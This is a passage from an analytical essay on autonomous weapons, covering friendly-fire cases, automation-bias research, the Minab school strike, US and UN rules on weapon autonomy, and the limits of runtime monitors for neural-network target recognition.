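- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. The inquiry thought that this picture would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.
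- Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. It had focused on generic threats, with too little attention to false alarms.

According to the Ministry of Defence, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had waited. But if the aircraft had really been a missile, waiting could have killed the crew. The drone's operator risks much less by cancelling an attack.

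On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. A US Central Command investigation found that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Having a second crew evidently did not prevent the mistake. The investigation also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but its public summary did not explain the misidentification. A Washington Post article reposted by the AI Incident Database reported that the military took more than 20 months to release the findings.

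Both crews had to judge a computer's output while seeing little of the evidence behind it. Patriot displays its output as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. An operator who sees only an icon marked "missile" has little reason to suspect that the object is an aircraft.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, investigated Patriot's performance in 2003 and 2004. Its full report is classified, but SpaceNews reported that the public summary criticised Patriot's excessive autonomy, its poor identification of aircraft and its inability to combine data from different sensors. The summary also called for operators to play a greater role in choosing targets. The Tornado's case suggests that operators need to do more than approve a target, since the Patriot crew already made the final decision to fire.

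Some of these weaknesses were already known. The board, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, thought the underlying problem was "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it properly. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), electronic identification had shown "low reliability" and some air-defence skills had "atrophied".

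The Royal Air Force's inquiry led to recommendations that aircraft check their identification equipment with a control authority after take-off, that the Tornado's cockpit warn the crew of every type of failure in that equipment, and that planners coordinate the use of airspace more closely. The Ministry of Defence was implementing them by May 2004. The US Army announced changes to Patriot's hardware, software and tactics later that year. The British measures reduced the number of misleading cases that a Patriot crew would have to judge within a minute.

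### Experiments on people who use automated advice

The Patriot crew's decision to fire on the Tornado resembles automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. Its two forms are errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants learned to distinguish friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of their wings and tail. They then classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most trials, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice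 was right.

In the easier trials, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. These figures seem to include trials in which the AI was right, which would understate the risk when it is wrong. For the trials with wrong advice, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, using a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

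Kahn and colleagues also reported that both groups rejected *correct* AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust, because it seems to include trials in which a cadet's first answer already matched the advice. A cadet who was right from the start and changed nothing would count as having rejected the AI's help. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, which is close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice (236 cadets with five easier trials each, and AI advice in 44% of them, gives about 519).

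The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often is more reliable, but its cause is unclear. The cadets had received military and AI training, but they also did better during practice (77% correct against 52%) and took the test three years later than the civilians. They responded sensibly to information about the adviser's quality, changing 8.5% of their answers when told that it was well tested and 4.6% when told that it was still in testing. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

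The experiment measured only errors of commission. A human on the loop is at least as likely to make an error of omission, by letting an attack proceed because nothing seems wrong. The participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas the patrol drone's operator would probably see the label "enemy carrier" first, which may make independent judgement harder.

Evidence from other fields suggests that expertise and motivation affect automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. Three studies that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four that found none also used experts on suitable tasks. This is encouraging for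 trained operators, although the experts in these studies did not have to judge within a minute whether a missile threatened their lives.

Reliable automation can make supervision worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. If 199 of a drone's 200 attacks are correct, its operator may get used to accepting its decisions. Time pressure also makes supervision harder. Borghoff and colleagues cite research by Hermanns and Teubner in which time pressure made people worse at telling correct AI output from faulty output, especially on complex tasks.

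An operator who notices a problem must still work out what to do. Scharre describes the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when frozen airspeed sensors caused the autopilot to disengage. The pilots identified the loss of airspeed readings within 11 seconds, while the aircraft was still flying normally. They then misunderstood what the aircraft was doing and stalled it, and all 228 people aboard died. One accident cannot establish how long a takeover usually takes, but this one shows that operators can recognise a fault quickly and still misunderstand the situation. An operator with 40 seconds to stop the patrol drone has a simpler task, because a single order to hold fire is enough.

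### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. It killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The strike involved AI-supported targeting with human approval, not an autonomous weapon. US forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps staff find and process targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, insisted that humans had approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. Accounts of the causes come from press reports. Officers had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence about an adjacent military base that once included the school building, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at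 fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reported that a Pentagon review also pointed to cuts in civilian-harm staff and reliance on the AI system. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026.

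### Four ways to improve supervision

Armed forces can give supervisors better displays, more training, fewer systems to watch, or alerts that direct their attention. The table gives estimates of whether each measure would have caught each of four errors, assuming that the patrol drone's radio link works.

| Measure | Tornado | Minab school | Excavator | Villagers' carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
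| Better displays | Probably, with a full picture of the airspace | Probably, with a recent image of the site | Probably, with clear video | Only if the wounded are visible |
| Training | Possibly, with practice on false alarms | Possibly, if reviewers learned to check the age of intelligence | Probably | Possibly |
| Fewer systems per operator | No | Possibly, with more time for each target | Possibly | Possibly |
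| Alerts | Possibly, with a warning about the missing codes | Only if officials had acted on them | No | No |

A good display shows evidence as well as conclusions. The drone's operator would probably recognise an excavator on clear video, but might approve the attack if the screen showed only a red square marked "military vehicle". According to Kahn and colleagues, research suggests that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, and that the best designs encourage people to check the system's output independently. One such design would ask the operator to identify the vehicle from the video before revealing the drone's answer. This takes time and cannot reveal people hidden inside the carrier.

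Training can teach operators when to doubt a system, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were fully trained and had been taught to trust the system. Too much doubt is also dangerous. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification and shot the aircraft down. Operators therefore need practice with realistic examples of both correct and incorrect output. For the drone, these could include farm machinery and captured vehicles, but instructors would have to think of such cases in advance.

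Giving each operator fewer systems mainly reduces the chance that two decisions come up at the same time. Suppose one person supervises ten drones, and each drone finds three vehicles at random times during a two-hour patrol. Each discovery needs 40 seconds of the operator's attention. The chance that a given discovery overlaps with one from another drone is about 26%. With two drones, it falls to about 3%. This measure would not have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because they were operating a single battery.

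Staffing may have mattered more at Minab. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, about one every 86 seconds. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American unit using Maven before 2026 had needed only 20 people to match the targeting performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review the intelligence behind each target. More reviewers could have given each target more attention, but they would still have needed a reason to question the site's record.

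Alerts can provide that reason if the relevant information is available somewhere. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a proposal to compare targets automatically with public sources such as Google Maps and flag discrepancies for human review. This could catch a school that appears on a public map, but not a field hospital that opened yesterday. The reports from Minab also suggest that a warning achieves little if a hurried official can ignore it. The software could block a target until someone records a new check, but people under enough pressure may record checks they have not made. Frequent false alarms would make this more likely.

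The drone's own data would not trigger an alert for the excavator or the villagers' carrier, because each vehicle matches the target library. The operator would have to notice the mistake without prompting, perhaps after an hour and a half of watching empty fields.

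## What rules should require when behaviour cannot be fully predicted

Testers cannot try every situation, monitors check only what their designers thought to include, and an operator may miss a mistake or lose the radio link. Somebody must still decide whether a patrol drone may fly, and the rules for that decision must specify how much a military needs to know about a weapon's behaviour before using it.

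There are three main positions. Many states and humanitarian organisations would prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and restrict the others. The Pentagon's 2023 rules permit a weapon once its developers have shown it is reliable enough, and then require monitoring. The current US administration wants to field weapons quickly and improve them through experience, because slow adoption leaves US forces exposed while opponents adapt.

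### Prohibiting weapons with unpredictable effects

The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, including attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to spell out what this means for autonomous weapons. In an August 2026 working paper, it backed a draft UN rule against using lethal autonomous weapons where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires (ICRC, 2026). It also supported requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and specific measures to preserve human judgement and control.

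UNIDIR warns that the situation can change after launch. A weapon may therefore pass every test and still hit something its users did not foresee.

The draft rule is about a weapon's effects, which can be much easier to predict than its behaviour. Nobody knows in advance what route the patrol drone will take around a barn, but the route matters little if the drone can harm only enemy soldiers. Similarly, users of the CAPTOR mine did not know which submarine it would attack, but they could be confident that it would not hit a fishing boat.

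How much the rule would restrict the patrol drone depends on how precisely the commander must predict its effects. The commander can reliably predict that the drone will drop at most one bomb, inside the square, within two hours, but not that the bomb will hit an enemy vehicle and no civilians if villagers live there. If the broad prediction were enough, almost any drone with one bomb and a good navigation system would comply. If the commander had to predict who would be harmed, the drone could patrol an empty desert but not an inhabited valley. The stricter reading fits the ICRC's reasoning better, because the law on indiscriminate attacks exists to protect civilians, and the commander cannot tell from a one-bomb limit whether the bomb will hit them.

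One objection is that no weapon has perfectly predictable effects. Artillery crews fire at places they cannot see, and the people who approved the Minab strike misjudged its effects disastrously without using an autonomous weapon. A rule that demanded perfect foresight would forbid much ordinary warfare, so states would have to agree on how much uncertainty is too much. Supporters of the rule can reply that autonomy adds another source of uncertainty. An artillery crew knows where it is aiming when it fires, but the drone's commander leaves the choice of target to software for up to two hours.

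Enforcement would also be difficult. A foreign inspector could count a country's drones but could not tell from the outside whether their software waits for an operator's approval. A government could comply during an inspection and change the setting the next day.

### The UN talks

States have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has been drafting possible rules. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, defines these weapons much as the Pentagon does, by their ability to identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The group had provisionally agreed on some of the wording, but none of it would be final until the whole text was agreed.

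The rule the ICRC supported comes from a July 2026 draft. The group circulated a revised draft in September and has since issued its final report, according to the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

The treaty's members met in Geneva in November 2026 but failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). They gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "instrument", and put off deciding whether it would be legally binding.

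The conference worked by consensus, so a few states could block a treaty that most wanted. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that it proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc also cites two EU diplomats who told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules.

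Russia's argument has some merit, because the ICRC itself presents the draft prohibition as a statement of existing law. But existing law does not specify what an engineer must build or what a commander must check. Requirements for traceability and explainability would, for example, make a manufacturer record why the patrol drone chose a vehicle. JURIST reported that most governments at the conference thought the present laws were not written with automated targeting in mind.

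Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the compromise a "significant step forward". The ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it regretted the outcome. The expert group may still recommend a non-binding text in 2028, so a state that wants to field the patrol drone before then will be bound only by existing law and its own rules.

### Proof before fielding: Directive 3000.09

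The best-known national rules of this kind are in the US Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that the system will work as expected and stay within its limits.

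An appropriate level of judgement has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, US diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. The directive does not require an operator to approve each attack, and its definition of an autonomous weapon covers systems that attack without such approval, though a Pentagon official says in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop".

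Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

The patrol drone would need both approvals because it searches for targets to attack. A warship's air-defence system would not need them if an operator supervises it and it fires only at objects such as missiles, to protect the ship from attacks too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise. It would still need testing and a legal review.

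**Realistic testing.** The directive requires tests in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries". For the patrol drone, a team playing the enemy could jam the radio link, build decoys out of heated metal, or park real carriers beside farm machinery. If the drone learned to ignore the decoys, the team should try something else.

**Analysis of emergent behaviour.** Emergent behaviour arises when parts or systems interact in ways that testing each one alone would not reveal. Suppose two patrol drones share their sightings, and each may attack only when its identification score reaches 0.95. One drone gives a vehicle a score of 0.85, too low for either drone to attack, and sends it to the other, which sends the same score back. If the first drone treats the returned score as an independent sighting, and both scores start from even odds, its score rises to about 0.97 and it attacks.

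**Termination of engagements.** A weapon that cannot keep an engagement within its limits must end it or ask an operator. A drone that has lost its link to the operator cannot ask, so it must end the engagement. This requirement would not have prevented the attack on the excavator, because that attack took place inside the permitted square and within the time limit.

**Retesting after changes.** Testers must check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features, and must identify any new operating states. The patrol drone's states might include searching, tracking, attacking and returning home. If an update allowed the drone to go directly from returning home to attacking, it would change the "state transition matrix", the table of permitted moves between states. Under the directive, such a change may require new operational tests of the whole system. A substantial change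 to the drone's algorithms, targets or surroundings could also require two new senior reviews.

An update that only retrained the drone's image software might leave the table of states unchanged, even though it changed which vehicles the drone attacked. The developers would still have to retest the drone, but the directive leaves more room for disagreement about how thorough the retesting must be.

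**Monitoring after fielding.** Before a weapon enters service, the senior officials must verify that there is a system for detecting changes in its surroundings, data and use that could cause failures. This monitoring works over weeks or months. For example, it might reveal that farmers in a region have bought a new type of tracked vehicle, and prompt engineers to retest the drones, but it would not detect that a drone is about to bomb a farmer.

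The directive allows some risk. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission, and states that this does not mean never engaging targets. That is sensible for a warship under attack, but the directive doesn't give a number, so the patrol drone's reviewers could accept one wrongful attack in a hundred or demand fewer than one in ten thousand.

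These requirements also depend on people carrying them out. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. In an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, officials acknowledged that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (described in Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects surveyed included weapons for target recognition.

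The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic testing, may also shrink. It approves test plans for major weapons and sets standards for collecting data after fielding. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). With far fewer staff, the office would struggle to examine a growing number of autonomous weapons that may change with every software update.

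### The commitment to detect and deactivate

The directive also incorporates five principles for military AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. One of them, "Governable", requires that AI systems be able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences" and that people be able to disengage or deactivate systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior". The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy contains a similar commitment, but it is not legally binding.

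To avoid a consequence, somebody has to act before it happens. But a military could satisfy the deactivation half of the principle by deactivating the patrol drone after its only bomb had landed. The directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon is stricter about timing, because operators must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". However, the directive does not require every autonomous weapon to be supervised in this way.

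Neither the principle nor the declaration defines "unintended". If the drone's developers intended it to attack every enemy carrier in the square, the attack on the villagers' carrier was intended behaviour with an unintended consequence. Being able to deactivate misbehaving drones would not help, because the drone would be doing what its developers intended.

### Fielding quickly and correcting mistakes

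President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, dated 5 June 2026, put more emphasis on speed. The White House argued that earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy" while competitors fielded AI with little regard for human oversight. It ordered agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to make the most advanced models available without delay.

The memorandum still calls for rigorous testing and for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness to include performing well outside the conditions a system was built for, a demanding standard that is hard to confirm by testing. It also orders officials to draw up standard test methods within 120 days and to plan a test range for national security AI.

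One provision of the memorandum is meant to prevent companies from disabling AI that troops depend on, or changing it significantly without government approval. This protects soldiers from losing a weapon during a battle. But if the patrol drone's manufacturer discovered a dangerous fault, it would have to persuade the military to ground the drones.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has argued for speed by pointing to Ukraine. He said the war showed the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", and that soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs should "rapidly iterate" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A spokesperson for the US counter-drone task force similarly refused to accept a "slow-moving bureaucracy" against a "fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*).

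This is a serious argument. If an enemy changes its jamming every month, a drone that spends a year in testing may be unable to cope with the latest jamming when it enters service. People the drone could have saved may also die during that year.

A simple model shows when it would be better to field the drone first. Suppose the drone would save *s* lives a month, and testing would delay it by *T* months. The drone has a hidden fault that would kill *h* people a month, and in service it would take *D* months to discover and fix. Testing would find the fault first with probability *q*. Fielding the drone immediately saves *sT* extra lives, but gives up the chance to prevent *hD* deaths by testing. It therefore saves more lives overall if

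*sT* > *qhD*

Suppose the drone saves 10 lives a month, the fault kills 20 people a month, and testing takes 12 months and has an 80% chance of finding the fault. Early fielding is then better only if the military discovers and fixes the fault within 7.5 months. The model treats all deaths as equally bad, although the people the drone saves may be soldiers and the people it kills may be civilians who never accepted the risk.

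*D* varies widely between faults. If the drone's navigation drifts by two kilometres, operators may find out within days because it misses its landing site. If the drone bombs a carrier full of wounded villagers, its records will show that it destroyed an enemy vehicle inside the square. Unless somebody visits the wreck or listens to the survivors, *D* could be longer than the war, and the engineers would not know there was a mistake to correct.

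The size of the first deployment also matters, because all the drones run the same software. Suppose a fault causes one wrongful attack in every 1,000 patrols, each drone flies three patrols a day, and engineers need two weeks to fix the fault after discovering it. With ten drones, the first wrongful attack would come after about a month on average, and another would be unlikely before the repair. With 1,000 drones, there would be about three wrongful attacks a day, so about 42 more would happen before the repair. A military that wants to learn from experience therefore has a strong reason to start with a few drones.

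Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, objected to the memorandum in a letter to Hegseth a week after it appeared. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allies and civilians. He also argued that opponents might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing such incidents, in the hope that a host country would close its bases or airspace to US forces. So enemy adaptation is also a reason to test, before fielding weapons, whether they can be manipulated.

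Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this threat, how it would prevent friendly fire, and whether the group developing its autonomous weapons had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. He requested answers by 26 June. NOTUS reported the following week that he had not yet received a reply.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have good reason to reject a drone that crashes or attacks their own troops, but less reason to reject one that occasionally kills foreign civilians without anyone noticing.

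Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

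The command is meant to bring buyers, engineers and front-line units together, which could shorten the time between finding a fault and fixing it. The mission statement Vincent quotes covers scale, cost and adaptation but does not mention testing or civilian harm. Much would depend on whether the people who collect reports from the front also look for harm missing from the drones' own data.

### The overdue update to the directive

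Memorandum 11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, or until about 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires a review of the directive every year. As of early December, the latest public version appears to be the one from January 2023, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon has changed its requirements for testing, monitoring or ending engagements.

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology could be outdated within six months. Annual reviews would help, but they would also give officials a regular opportunity to loosen requirements that had become inconvenient.

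*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests broadening the directive so that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike counts as a weapon system in its own right. At Minab, US forces used such software to support targeting for ordinary missiles. The 2023 definitions focus on the weapon that attacks, so a wider definition could bring more of this software under the directive's testing and review requirements.

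### The Senate's proposed rules

Congress could make some of these requirements harder for the Pentagon to change. On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual law that sets US defence policy. The draft endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association. It would also write the directive's review process into law and require that:

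- human operators can supervise a system and intervene or terminate its operation
- the system has fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- its controllers receive adequate monitoring data
- it keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets
- the Pentagon maintains a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The committee's rules are more specific than the directive about what a supervisor needs. For example, the patrol drone might have to send its operator the image of a vehicle and the reasons it classified the vehicle as hostile. But the rules don't seem to specify what the drone should do if the radio link fails and no operator can supervise it or take manual control. A strict reading would require the drone to hold fire until the link returned, while a looser one would require only that the controls work when there is a link.

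The repository could help engineers correct mistakes sooner. If an operator stopped a drone from bombing an excavator, the near miss would go on record, and engineers could correct the target library for every other drone. But the repository can contain only events that somebody recognises as mistakes. Investigators could recognise more of them by comparing the records of target selection with reports from hospitals and villagers.

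The draft had not reached the Senate floor by mid-June, according to NOTUS. Its provisions can bind the Pentagon only if they remain in the final act.

### What each position would require of the patrol drone

The table applies the three positions to the patrol drone. The entries for fast fielding are the most speculative, because the Pentagon has not published detailed rules for it.

| Situation | Prohibit unpredictable effects | Require proof first | Field quickly and correct |
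|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first mission | Show that the commander can anticipate whom the bomb may harm | Pass realistic tests, a legal review and two senior reviews | Pass shorter tests, then go to a front-line unit |
| Villagers live in the square | Do not fly, or attack only with close human control | Fly if tests and reviews covered such areas | Fly, and investigate reports of harm |
| The radio link fails | Hold fire unless the effects remain predictable | Attack only if the drone has approval to do so without a link | Follow the current software, and change it if it causes trouble |
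| Engineers change the image software | Check that the effects are still predictable | Retest, and repeat the senior reviews if the change is large | Install it quickly and watch the results |

Fast correction could work well for the faulty navigation receiver, because the fault leaves clear evidence. Realistic testing would have a good chance of exposing the excavator problem if the testers included farm machinery. Only the strict version of the prohibition would reliably protect the people in the villagers' carrier, because it would keep the drone from attacking on its own in places where such people might be.

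The enemy could exploit that protection by moving its own carriers into villages, where the drone could attack them only with an operator's involvement. It could then jam the link to keep the operator from being involved. A military that rejects the prohibition for this reason has to rely on some means of recognising the villagers during the 40 seconds before release.

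## Whether a monitor can recognise an unfamiliar situation or a wrong target

Instruments can measure the patrol drone's distance from the edge of its square. Scott and colleagues give similar examples from aviation, such as engine heat and an aircraft's location within authorised airspace.

No instrument measures whether a vehicle is a lawful target. An infrared camera with 640 by 480 pixels produces 307,200 numbers per image, and the same excavator produces different numbers from every angle and distance. Nobody can write a formula that separates excavators from tanks using those numbers, so engineers train a neural network on labelled examples. A monitor has no such formula to check the network against either. Safety engineers usually check a component against another source of the same information, but Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches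 for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to neural networks.

Dario and colleagues study cameras that find the runway for a landing aircraft. They divide monitors into three types:

- **Operating-conditions monitors** check whether the system is working in the conditions its designers specified, such as daylight.
- **Unfamiliar-input monitors** check whether an image differs from the training images. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection.
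- **Model-error monitors** look for signs in the network's internal activity or output that its answer is wrong.

A network may be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one, so the last two types can give different results.

Monitors of operating conditions are the easiest to verify because they apply explicit rules to measurements, but they can check only conditions that are measured. The specification for the runway system required clear daylight without fog or rain, but the image data included no record of the weather, so the monitor checked only the aircraft's position and angle.

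### Measuring how unfamiliar an image is

One common method treats each image as a point in space and measures its distance from the training images:

1. Engineers pass the training images through the network and record the numbers that its last hidden layer produces for each one. With 256 numbers, each image becomes a point in a 256-dimensional space.
2. They measure the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour.
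3. They choose a threshold that 99% of these distances fall below.
4. In operation, the monitor finds the point for each new image and raises an alarm if the nearest training point is further away than the threshold.

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested this method on radar images of ten types of military vehicle. The team, which included US Navy and Air Force researchers, trained 50 networks on simulated images with heavy noise added and examined four of them closely. The network that did best on real radar images had these results:

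| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1.6% | 96.1% |
| Simulated, without noise | 90.6% | 93.5% |
| Real radar, similar viewing angle | 32.1% | 87.2% |
| Real radar, much steeper viewing angle | 95.6% | 80.7% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% | Not applicable |

The monitor flagged images unrelated to the task, but it also flagged most of the noise-free images, which the network nearly always classified correctly. On the 1,345 real images from a similar angle, it flagged 96 of the network's 172 errors (56%) and 336 of its 1,173 correct answers (29%). The alarms were still somewhat informative, since the network was wrong about 22% of the flagged images and 8% of the others. Rainey and colleagues concluded that unfamiliarity cannot serve as a proxy for performance. The heavy noise in training probably increased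 the mismatch between alarms and errors.

The researchers set the threshold to flag about 1% of familiar images, but the four networks' monitors flagged between 16% and 32% of the real images from a similar angle. The false-alarm rate measured in a simulator may therefore be far lower than the rate on a battlefield.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that such errors are inherent in the approach, because being far from the training data is not the same as being unfamiliar. For example, a network that learned to separate tanks from lorries by their tracks might place an excavator close to the tanks, even if it had never seen one in training. They found that larger models, more data and training on examples of unusual inputs do not solve the problem.

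### Controlling the rate of false alarms

Conformal anomaly detection sets the threshold to limit false alarms. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied it to a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, partly funded the work. The car approached a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km an hour while a neural network, trained only in light rain, estimated the distance from camera images. In one run with heavier rain, the network's error reached almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

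In one version of their monitor, a second network gives each image a strangeness score. The researchers calculated this score for 2,040 ordinary images kept out of training. For a new image, the monitor calculates *p*, the share of those images with a score at least as high. If ten of the 2,040 score at least as high as the new image, *p* is about 0.005. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever *p* was below 0.01 would do so for roughly 1% of ordinary images.

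One strange image may be a fluke, so the monitor combines several. In a simplified version, it multiplies together a factor of 1/(2√*p*) for each image. A typical image with *p* = 0.5 contributes about 0.7, and a strange one with *p* = 0.01 contributes 5. One strange image and four typical ones give a product of only 1.25, but five strange images in a row give 3,125.

Cai and Koutsoukos ran 200 simulations, 92 of them with rain heavier than in training. Depending on its settings, this monitor raised between zero and two false alarms in the 108 ordinary runs and flagged all 92 runs with heavier rain. It responded in about a second or less, which would use little of the patrol drone's 40 seconds.

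These are excellent results for detecting heavy rain, but they do not show how well the monitor detects errors. In a second experiment, the researchers painted lines on a simulated road to mislead a self-driving car. Their method flagged the lines in all 105 runs, including the 36 in which the car did not crash. The limit on false alarms depends on new images coming from the same source as the 2,040 ordinary ones, and it does not hold exactly for video because consecutive frames are too similar.

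### Estimating uncertainty

A network can also give a confidence score with each answer. The scores are calibrated if, for example, the network is correct on 95% of the images it scores at 0.95. Even then, one in twenty of those answers is wrong. The patrol drone's rule requires a score of at least 0.95 before an attack, so the rule depends heavily on calibration.

*A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) distinguishes two types of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation that more data cannot remove, as with a coin toss, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. If a distant vehicle covers only six pixels in a drone's image, extra training may not help the drone identify it, but flying closer might. If the drone has never seen a certain type of tractor, its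 developers can add pictures of that tractor to the training data.

Engineers can estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several networks with different starting values and measuring how much their answers differ. If five networks gave an unfamiliar tractor five different labels, the disagreement would reveal a problem. But if all five had learned from the faulty target library, they would probably all label the excavator a military vehicle with high confidence, and this method would miss the error.

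Confidence scores are even less useful when the network misses something completely. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring object detectors, notes that a missed object may leave no detection, and therefore no score. If the drone's software does not detect a bystander, it has no low confidence score to report.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a monitor for this kind of error. They labelled a photograph unsafe if a standard detector had missed anyone in it. They then trained the monitor to compare the detector's internal activity with the output of a separate, general-purpose vision network. The monitor rejects an image if the two differ too much.

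The researchers compared the monitors by how often each one rated a random unsafe image as more dangerous than a random safe image. Guessing would give 50%. On ordinary photographs, three methods that measure unfamiliarity scored between 52% and 54%, while the new monitor scored 93%. It still scored 80% on unusual images such as drawings, toys and scenes in bad weather. The comparison favours the new monitor because only that monitor learned from labelled failures.

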